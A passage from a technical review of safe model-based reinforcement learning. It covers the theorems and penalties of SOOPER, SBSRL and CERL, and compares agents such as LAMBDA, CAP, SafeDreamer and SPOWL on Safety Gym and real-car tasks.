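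Before each action, the agent computes a pessimistic cost for taking that action and then following the prior policy $\hat\pi$:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\kappa\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

It predicts these steps with the average model, and the penalty covers the model's error, as in CAP. The agent takes the action only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

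where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost it has really incurred so far in the episode. Otherwise it hands control to the prior policy and doesn't take it back. Here is an invented episode with a budget of 15 and no discounting.

| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic cost of the action, then the prior policy | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | New policy |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 | New policy |
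| 3 | 5 | 12 | 17 | Prior policy until the end |

The switch to the prior policy at step 3 comes early enough because the check at step 2 already accounted for it. The check bounded the expected total cost of taking the action at step 2 and then following the prior policy at 11, including the 2 units already incurred. The same reasoning applies at every step, and the prior policy is assumed to be safe from the start. This is the proof of SOOPER's first theorem, which states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every episode's policy satisfies the constraint.

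The agent trains its new policy inside the world model, where it may try any action. A predicted episode ends whenever the check would fail, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid switching to the prior policy when it can earn more by continuing with its own. This training problem has no explicit constraint, so any standard algorithm can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent on the cart-pole and race-car tasks got no signal that it was triggering the prior policy, and it kept incurring high costs.

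Their second theorem bounds the regret (the reward lost while learning) over $N$ episodes. With a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, the regret grows at most in proportion to

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which is true for very smooth kernels. Even so, the bound can take a long time to become informative. If $\Gamma$ stayed at 10, the first factor would be about 3,200, and $3{,}200\sqrt N$ falls below $N$ only after 10 million episodes, leaving out constants.

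### How large SOOPER's penalty would have to be

The first theorem requires the penalty weight

$$\kappa=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt D)\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is the highest cost of a step or the kernel's largest value, whichever is greater, and $\sigma_w$ is the noise level. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state components, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, the weight is $99\times3\times20=5{,}940$. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 6 to the cost of every step, although a real step costs at most 1.

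If the uncertainty stays at 0.001, the discounted penalties sum to 594, while the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. To keep the penalties below a budget of 25, the uncertainty would have to average less than about 0.00004. An agent that could learn about each state-action pair only from visits to that pair would need about 23 million visits to each to reach that level. These figures assume $\beta=2$, which is low. With four components and $\delta=0.05$, the formula that Vignola and colleagues use gives a $\beta$ of at least 3.3, which raises the weight to about 9,700.

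Less noise makes the weight larger. When the noise is large compared with the model's error, the predicted and true distributions of the next state overlap almost completely, so they lead to similar future costs. With less noise, they overlap less, and the future costs can differ more. At a noise level of 0.01, the weight would be 59,400, and for a simulator without noise, the formula gives no finite weight.

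SOOPER would remain safe under such a penalty, because the check would fail at the first step of nearly every episode and the agent would keep running its prior policy. In the experiments, the agents improved well beyond their prior policies, so the weights must have been far smaller relative to the measured uncertainty, as CAP's were.

### SOOPER in simulation, on images and on a race car

The practical version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by the standard deviation across a neural ensemble. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with altered physics, using SPiDR's cost penalty, and then let each agent learn under the correct physics. On all five tasks, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and no other method that was safe on a given task earned clearly more reward. Wendl and colleagues estimated each cost from 128 episodes, so these tests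 quite precisely measure the expected cost, which is the quantity the theorem concerns.

SOOPER also remained safe under noise that the theory doesn't cover. When Wendl and colleagues added uniform random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, it performed about as well as before, although its prior policies had never encountered such disturbances.

In the image-based test, the agent saw three consecutive 64×64 greyscale images of the cart and pole. It learned its dynamics model on the output of an image encoder from the prior policy's training. It stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible reward. This task is easier than navigating from a robot's own camera, since the images probably show everything that matters for safety.

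On a Safety Gym navigation task, SOOPER started from a policy trained on two million recorded steps, and it again stayed safe and earned more reward than the other methods. The prior policy also helped the agent learn. In a further test with the radius of the goal area halved, an agent that used a hand-written braking rule as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that started their new policy from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

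The hardest test used a real remote-controlled car, which makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost is mainly the car's kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, so a gentle touch adds little. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout learning. It also stayed within the budget when it started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car. Both results are averages over five training runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. But few methods in this field have learned on a fast physical machine.

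### Checking a finite number of sampled models

SOOPER's penalty is large because it has to cover the worst model in an infinite set. SBSRL, presented at ICML 2026, instead draws $M$ complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in each of them, with a margin:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\;\le\; d-\Delta_\zeta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M .$$

After each episode, the agent clips any sampled function that leaves the calibrated set. The proof treats the true dynamics as fixed and requires only one of the $M$ samples to lie within a distance $\zeta$ of them everywhere. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference between that sample and the true dynamics. By contrast, the 83% figure for LAMBDA's five samples comes from treating the true dynamics as one more random draw.

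Vignola and colleagues give the number of samples that makes this likely:

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\big(1-e^{-D(B^2/2+\varphi)}\big)} .$$

Here $e^{-\varphi}$ is the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. The table shows the result for four state components and $\delta=0.05$.

| Bound $B$ on the kernel norm | Chance of staying within $\zeta$ | Samples needed |
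|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1,200 |
| 1 | 5% | 3.6 million |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5 billion |

A larger $\zeta$ would reduce the number of samples, but it also widens the margin, which is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt D\,\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step. With 100 steps, $C_{\max}=1$ and noise of 0.1, the margin is 200,000 times $\zeta$. Using up 5 units of the budget therefore requires $\zeta=0.000025$, and a random function almost never stays that close to zero, so $M$ would be astronomical. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

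To encourage exploration, SBSRL uses a second constraint instead of SOOPER's bonus for uncertainty. This constraint requires each episode's total uncertainty to exceed a threshold. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already visits enough uncertain states, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can reach the threshold, there is little left to learn and exploration ends.

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that SBSRL runs is safe, and the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. "Optimal" here means best among the policies that the agent can reach from its starting policies by continuous changes while staying inside the truly safe set by some margin.

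With Gaussian processes and 30 samples, SBSRL met its constraint in every episode on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, while a version that applied the constraint only to the average model violated it on both. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe. However, the proof doesn't cover the main experiments, because they use the TS1 scheme from PETS, which draws a new random model at every step. When Vignola and colleagues kept the same functions throughout training, as the proof requires, they saw no violations either. Drawing new complete functions after each episode led to very small violations on the cart-pole task.

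They also built a version with five neural networks and a cost critic that estimates the future cost under each network separately. On five simulated tasks, it stayed safe in all 25 training runs per task and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. On the same kind of race car that SOOPER learned to drive, it improved on its starting policy over 75 episodes and remained within its cost budget of 15. A version that averaged the five cost estimates had higher costs during training. Both versions began with the same model and critics, so the difference is fairly direct evidence that the pessimism mattered, though it comes from only three runs.

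### CERL and log barriers

A safe set is useful only if the policy stays inside it while the agent updates the policy. A Lagrange multiplier doesn't ensure this, since it rises only after the predicted cost has exceeded the budget. CERL, by As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, uses a log barrier instead. Let $\bar J_c(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost that any model in an ensemble predicts. The agent maximises

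$$J(\pi)+\eta\,\log\big(d-\bar J_c(\pi)\big).$$

(The printed formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which would be right if the agent were minimising $J$.) As the cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The marginal penalty on cost is $\eta$ divided by the unused budget, so it grows before the agent reaches the limit. With $\eta=1$, the penalty is 0.1 when 10 units are left, 1 when one unit is left and 10 when 0.1 units are left.

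A large update could still carry the policy past the barrier. CERL's optimiser, log-barrier stochastic gradient descent, therefore takes smaller steps near the boundary. It can guarantee that every policy during training is safe if the objective and the constraint are smooth, the first policy is safe and the gradient estimates are right on average. A gradient computed through an inaccurate world model may not be right on average, and As and colleagues accept that they can't verify these conditions, so the evidence for CERL's safety is experimental.

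Log barriers do have proofs in other settings. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) proves convergence with safe exploration for a policy-gradient method that learns without a simulator. The earlier general analysis would have shown only that the method approaches a point where small changes stop helping, and halving the error would have taken 128 times as many samples.

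CERL was tested on three Safety Gym tasks with images, extra obstacles and a budget of 25. Of the three methods compared, only CERL stayed within the budget throughout training. LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. LAMBDA finished slightly ahead on one task. CERL uses a different optimiser from LAMBDA and an ensemble instead of SWAG. As and colleagues believe the optimiser was crucial, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. ActSafe later combined the same kind of ensemble and optimiser with deliberate exploration.

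### What a neural ensemble leaves unproved

| Method | Proved | Tested with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Safe in every episode; final policy nearly optimal | Image-based navigation, after an unsafe warm-up |
| SOOPER | Safe in every episode; average loss of reward shrinks | Simulated robots, cart-pole from images, real car |
| SBSRL | Safe in every episode; stops with a nearly optimal policy | Simulated robots, real car |
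| CERL | Nothing for the complete method | Image-based navigation |

The proofs require the true dynamics to stay within the calibrated set. An ensemble gives a mean and a standard deviation, but no theorem gives a $\beta$ for which the resulting bounds hold everywhere. Recalibration can widen the bounds until they fit recorded data, but this gives little assurance about states the agent hasn't visited. For SBSRL, one of the five networks would also have to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. Vignola and colleagues write that their neural version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

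The theorems also assume that the agent observes the full state, but an image may not show a hazard behind a box. Latent predictors can agree even in an unfamiliar place, as they did in Wen and colleagues' maze test, and a penalty based on their disagreement would then be too small where the proof most depends on it.

Another gap is in the optimisation. The theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL apply to policies that pass the worst-case test, but the implemented algorithms only approximate that test with penalties, barriers or multipliers. SOOPER is less exposed to this problem because its check before each action works for any policy, so its proof doesn't depend on how the agent trained the new one. When Wendl and colleagues combined the check with a different training algorithm, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly.

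Although their constants are far too large to use in practice, the theorems still help a designer by reducing the safety of a complicated learning system to a few claims that can be investigated separately. For SOOPER, the main ones are that the prior policy is safe and that the pessimistic estimate of its cost is high enough. Both concern a fixed policy, so a designer can run it repeatedly under supervision, from many different states, and compare the estimates with its actual costs. States that only the new policy would reach need the most attention, because the prior policy may have to take over there.

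## Results on Safety Gym and similar benchmarks

The proofs don't cover neural networks, so most evidence about how these agents behave comes from simulated robots. The standard test is Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019 with results for several model-free methods. Later agents try to match the reward of those methods with less data and fewer safety violations.

### Robots, tasks and obstacles

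The name of a Safety Gym task gives the robot, the job and the difficulty level. PointGoal1 is the level 1 task in which a simple robot called Point has to reach a marked circle. When the robot arrives, the circle moves to a new random place, so a fast robot can collect the reward many times in one episode. In Push tasks the robot pushes a box into the circle, and in Button tasks it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. The robot gets a large reward for each success and small rewards for progress. The other robots are Car, which steers by driving its two front wheels separately, and Doggo, which walks on four legs.

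The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area or touches an obstacle, such as a pillar, a fragile vase or a moving object called a gremlin. Level 2 has more of these areas and obstacles.

SG6, the standard set, consists of PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, with the usual budget of 25 per episode.

Most recent work uses Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym. Latyshev and colleagues note that it includes all the original tasks and that nobody maintains Safety Gym any more. It also adds new robots and tasks in which a walking or running robot must stay below a speed limit.

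Tasks with the same name can differ between papers, so their scores can't be compared reliably. Huang and colleagues moved the cameras and also changed the sensor readings to make them easier for a model to learn. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses Safety Gym tasks modified to speed up training.

### Final return, final cost and cost rate

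Most papers report three numbers that Ray and colleagues proposed. The final return and final cost are the average total reward and total cost per episode once training is over. As and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both measure them on ten test episodes, during which the agent doesn't learn. The cost rate covers the training itself. It is the total cost of all $T$ training steps divided by $T$:

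$$\rho_c=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t .$$

As and colleagues call this the cost regret, although it doesn't compare the agent with the best safe policy, as regret usually does.

The cost rate doesn't reflect how long training lasts, so an agent that learns quickly can do less harm in total than a slower one with a lower cost rate.

Huang and colleagues rank any agent that meets the budget above any agent that doesn't. Among agents that meet it, they rank those with higher returns higher, and if returns are similar, those whose cost fell faster. This rule treats the budget as a constraint, but it is harsh on agents just over the limit. With a budget of 25, an agent with a cost of 26 ranks below an agent with a cost of 24 that never completes the task.

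### LAMBDA and the model-free baselines

As and colleagues trained LAMBDA for one or two million steps per task. The model-free reference agents normally train for ten million, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1. The table's last column is the cost rate multiplied by the number of training steps.

| Task | Training steps | Final return | Final cost (budget 25) | Cost rate | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
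| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 | 34,000 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 | 43,000 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 | 36,000 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 | 34,000 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 | 76,000 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 | 92,000 |

LAMBDA finished within the budget on all six tasks. But during training, its cost rate exceeded 0.025, the rate that corresponds to the budget, on every task except PointPush1, which it didn't learn.

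The result is less certain for CarGoal1, PointPush1 and PointButton1, where the final cost was only 2 to 4 below the limit. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 25, an average over ten episodes from each of five training runs would have a standard error of about 3.5.

As and colleagues also compared LAMBDA with three model-free methods, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, after the same number of steps. Before averaging over tasks, they divided each result by that of PPO, which is PPO-Lagrangian without the constraint. For the final cost, they counted only the part above the budget.

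| Method | Return (PPO = 1) | Cost above the budget (PPO = 1) | Cost rate (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| CPO | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0 | 0.47 |

LAMBDA was slightly less safe per training step than the two Lagrangian methods, so its safety advantage during training comes from needing fewer steps. At the rate the budget allows, an agent would take 250,000 unsafe steps over ten million training steps, about seven times LAMBDA's total on PointGoal1.

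The average return exaggerates LAMBDA's lead because it depends heavily on DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA scored 5.4 times as much as PPO. PPO's return on that task was only about 1.1, so the ratio has a very small denominator. Without DoggoGoal1, the averages are 0.75 for LAMBDA, 0.98 for CPO, 0.38 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.17 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO had the highest return but exceeded the cost budget on every task. LAMBDA's return was about twice that of TRPO-Lagrangian, the better of the two baselines that came close to meeting the budget.

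The agents also had different inputs. LAMBDA learned from camera images, while the model-free methods used the simulated distance sensor, following the protocol of Ray and colleagues. The sensor should have made the tasks easier, which makes LAMBDA's lead in data efficiency more impressive.

When training LAMBDA's cost predictor, As and colleagues give unsafe steps more weight, which raises the predicted costs even where all the models agree. Part of LAMBDA's caution may therefore come from this weighting rather than from model uncertainty. The comparison with model-free methods can't separate this effect from that of choosing the highest of five cost estimates.

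### CAP's violations per episode

Ma and colleagues counted the episodes that exceeded the cost limit. This count is easier to interpret than a cost rate but doesn't distinguish a small excess from a large one. They compared CAP with two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, on HalfCheetah and the image-based Car-Racing task. All the agents in this comparison had the same kind of input. The model-free methods trained for 1,000 episodes, while CAP trained for 100 on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing.

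| Task and method | Episodes | Final return | Final cost | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (budget 152): CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah: PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah: FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| Car-Racing (budget 0): CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Car-Racing: PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| Car-Racing: FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

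On HalfCheetah, CAP and PPO-Lagrangian reached almost the same return. CAP violated the limit in 1.7% of its episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 10.8%. PPO-Lagrangian also needed ten times as many episodes, so it had about 60 times as many violations.

After 100 episodes, the model-free methods had no violations because, as Ma and colleagues explain, their robots couldn't run yet. Comparing violations after equal amounts of data would therefore favour the agent that had learned least. Comparing them at equal return avoids this problem.

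Without the uncertainty penalty, the same planner and world model violated the limit in most HalfCheetah episodes, so the world model alone doesn't explain why CAP had few violations there.

The Car-Racing result is weaker. CAP skidded in 93 of its 200 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian skidded in 101 of its first 200; after that, the car stood still and did not skid. Ma and colleagues write in their main text that CAP significantly reduced violations compared with the baselines, but they write in their appendix that CAP had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian, which contradicts their table. The difference between 93 and 101 is too small to matter much either way.

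FOCOPS is a better comparison on this task because it did learn to drive. After 200 episodes, its return was 16.2, with 172 violating episodes. CAP had a higher return with about half as many violating episodes, and FOCOPS needed many more episodes to match CAP's return.

These returns can't be compared with SafeDreamer's on its version of Car-Racing. The best unconstrained agent in CAP's experiments scored 49 and the best in SafeDreamer's scored 775, so the experiments evidently differed in much more than their safety methods.

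### SafeDreamer with a budget of 2

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer with image inputs on every SG6 task except DoggoGoal1, with five training runs per task. After two million steps, the BSRP-Lag version of SafeDreamer had 94.3% lower cost than LAMBDA at similar reward. LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and the model-free methods all had the same cost limit of 2.

The same number was still a much stricter limit for BSRP-Lag, because BSRP-Lag adds up the cost estimates that LAMBDA averages. It also uses a higher discount factor (0.997 instead of 0.995), so later costs count for more. If a policy spread its cost evenly over a long episode, LAMBDA's test would accept about 2.5 unsafe steps per episode and BSRP-Lag's only about 0.1, with the settings that Huang and colleagues used.

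A cost reduction of 94.3% is a factor of about 18, but we can't identify the cause from the percentage alone. The stricter test could explain the whole reduction if LAMBDA was meeting its own limit. If LAMBDA was exceeding it, something else must have contributed, such as SafeDreamer's more accurate world model.

LAMBDA may also not have been well tuned. For new safety tasks, As and colleagues recommend first adjusting the initial Lagrange multiplier and the related penalty settings. Huang and colleagues lowered the budget from 25 to 2 and made each action last four simulator steps instead of two, but kept LAMBDA's original penalty settings. LAMBDA starts with an extremely small penalty on cost, so it may need different settings to reach the lower budget in the same time. Huang and colleagues were more generous to the model-free methods in one respect, giving them larger networks than usual.

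The SafeDreamer experiments also included a rerun of MBPPO-Lagrangian, which Jayant and Bhatnagar introduced in 2022. It trains a PPO-Lagrangian policy on episodes generated by an ensemble of dynamics networks, so it is close to the simplest combination of a world model and a constraint. On sensor versions of PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, its reward stopped rising once its cost had fallen to a fairly low level, and SafeDreamer achieved higher reward and lower cost. The cost budget was again 2, rather than the usual 25. The larger budget would have given MBPPO-Lagrangian more room to keep improving, so the result is poor evidence of how it performs under its normal conditions.

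Another baseline planned its actions with the real simulator instead of a learned model, so it had no model error. It still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where obstacles move. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon and lack of a cost critic. Computational demands also limited it to 150 action sequences per round, compared with 500 for SafeDreamer's planner. Some violations therefore don't come from an inaccurate model, and a penalty on model uncertainty can't prevent those.

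SafeDreamer also drove a car through traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. After four million steps, it reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2. A PPO agent with a safety penalty in its reward arrived 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1. Training and testing used the same road, although the positions of the other vehicles varied. Ten successes in ten drives are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%.

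### SPOWL and newer baselines

In 2025, Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with world-model and model-free methods. Every agent received sensor readings and trained for five million steps. The table gives the final return and final cost on the SG6 tasks. CVPO was the strongest model-free method overall, and TD-MPC2 is the unconstrained agent that SPOWL builds on.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | CVPO | TD-MPC2 |
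|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 15.3 / 22.9 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 22.6 | 27.4 / 179 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 10.4 / 25.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.1 / 53.6 | 33.4 / 103 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 20.2 / 34.8 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

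SPOWL's average return is 19.9, twice LAMBDA's, and its average cost is 2.5, compared with LAMBDA's 16.3. The comparison isn't fair, because SPOWL had up to five times as much data and didn't have to learn from images. Still, safe agents can now do better on these tasks than LAMBDA did in 2022.

SPOWL's cost rate during training averaged 0.020, compared with 0.032 for CVPO. Over five million steps, SPOWL's rate amounts to about 100,000 unsafe steps per task. LAMBDA averaged about half as many because its training was much shorter.

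The cost limits differed again. CVPO had a limit of 25, so its cost of 22.9 on PointGoal1 satisfies the CMDP constraint. SPOWL aimed for almost no cost, with a limit of 0.1 on its estimate of future cost. PPO-Lagrangian is the only baseline that Latyshev and colleagues also ran with a limit of 2.

SafeDreamer's results differ widely between two studies. Huang and colleagues, using images, found that it matched an unconstrained agent's reward on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 with almost no cost. Latyshev and colleagues, using sensor readings, found that it earned about half of TD-MPC2's reward on PointGoal1, with a cost of 10.3 that varied greatly between runs.

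The different inputs may explain some of this. For sensor tasks, Huang and colleagues had changed the readings and computed cost from the model's reconstruction of them instead of using the cost network. A rerun on the standard readings might not have that advantage. SafeDreamer's failure on AntGoal1, a task outside SG6, was partly a software problem. Latyshev and colleagues explain that SafeDreamer couldn't begin collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and episodes on this task can end sooner. Its return of 0.2 there is therefore weak evidence about safe learning with a world model.

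### Gains from better models

LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and SPOWL build on successively stronger learning algorithms, so their scores would probably have improved even without changes to how the agents handle safety. This is clearest on DoggoGoal1, where SPOWL started from an algorithm, TD-MPC2, that could already make the robot walk. TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 27.9 there without any constraint, while SafeDreamer earned 1.1.

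More pessimism about model error also did not go with a better ranking. LAMBDA uses the most, SafeDreamer uses none, and SPOWL applies it only to the cost of single steps within a plan. If pessimism were the main reason for low cost on these tasks, LAMBDA should have done better than the other two.

These results don't show that pessimism is useless, because the agents differ in many other ways. A fair test varies only the pessimism, with the same world model, budget and training algorithm. CAP's experiment without a penalty comes close, as does SBSRL's test of averaging its five cost estimates.

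Small choices in training the cost predictor can affect the outcome. On PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, Huang and colleagues varied how heavily SafeDreamer's cost loss weights unsafe steps. The weight affected how fast the cost fell, and they suggest a higher weight may help. If two agents differ in this weight, readers could easily attribute its effect to the agents' uncertainty estimates.

### Low cost from doing nothing

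In these navigation tasks, the robot starts each episode in a safe place. Huang and colleagues point out that it could achieve zero cost by staying there. A low final cost is therefore meaningful only when considered with the return.

On DoggoGoal1, CVPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 2 all finished with zero cost and zero return. By final cost alone, they were safer than SPOWL, but CPO took about 112,000 unsafe steps during training without learning anything useful. In Latyshev and colleagues' table, no model-free method earned any reward on DoggoGoal1, and the best model-free return on AntGoal1 was 5.1, compared with 38.9 for SPOWL, although they write that model-free methods learned both tasks successfully.

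Averaging over tasks can hide such failures. SafeDreamer's cost of 0.3 on PointButton1 lowers its average cost, even though its return of 0.1 indicates that it pressed hardly any buttons.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) better accounts for both reward and safety in its comparison of model-free methods on level-2 tasks. It runs ten existing methods with a budget of zero and marks every result in which the reward is negative or the probability of safety is below 50%. It then highlights a method's reward only if the method is safe at least half the time, and its safety only if the reward is positive. Under these rules, neither a robot that stands still nor a reckless one can come out best.

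### Does the data advantage remain?

The older comparisons overstate how much data a world model saves. LAMBDA, CAP and SafeDreamer were all compared with on-policy methods such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learn from the current policy's experience and then discard it. Off-policy methods store their experience and learn from each step many times, without a world model. Some of the tenfold savings may therefore come from reusing data.

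Off-policy methods were long a weak alternative for safe reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues explain that most existing methods are on-policy because off-policy critics tend to underestimate cost and off-policy exploration ignores the cost budget. CAL addressed the underestimation with conservative cost estimates. It also makes many learning updates for each real step, which, like training in a world model, uses more computation to reduce the data needed. COX-Q addresses both the underestimation and the exploration problem.

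None of these published experiments compares COX-Q with a world model. Li and colleagues left out model-based methods such as SafeDreamer because of what they call fundamental differences. The results can't be compared indirectly either, because they used a budget of 10 for navigation and 5 for tasks with a speed limit, and only two of their five navigation tasks, PointGoal2 and PointPush1, belong to SG6.

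The best available evidence is the comparison between SPOWL and CVPO, since both are off-policy. After five million steps each, SPOWL had a much higher return on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, PointButton1, their returns were equal, but CVPO's cost was ten times as high. World models therefore still had an advantage over one good off-policy method in 2025. Their advantage over on-policy methods is well established, but it is not yet known whether they also have one over CAL and COX-Q.

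Li and colleagues suggest combining COX-Q's exploration rule with a world model such as SafeDreamer's to reduce costs early in training.

### Computing time

World models reduce the real experience needed but require more computation. LAMBDA needs 18 hours for a million steps on one graphics card. Learning updates take up about 14 of those hours, based on the time of about half a second that As and colleagues give for each update. In real time, the same steps would take 67 minutes with Car and 167 with Doggo, so computation would take up most of the training time even with Doggo.

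Agents that plan before every action need more computation per step. CAP's planner predicts 75,000 steps to choose one action on HalfCheetah and 120,000 on Car-Racing. Ma and colleagues report about 10 hours per run on one graphics card. If that applies to CAP's own runs, they take 50 to 100 hours per million steps.

Later agents reduce this computation in different ways. SafeDreamer's planning versions predict about 45,000 steps per decision, and BSRP-Lag predicts none. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead and uses its critics to estimate what follows. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL still needs more computation than a model-free method.

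The kind of efficiency that matters depends on where the agent learns. In a fast simulator, ten million extra steps take little time and collisions harm nobody, so a model-free method may be more practical. On a physical robot, every step takes time, may cause damage and may need a person watching. As and colleagues cite the need for human supervision as a particular reason to learn from less data.
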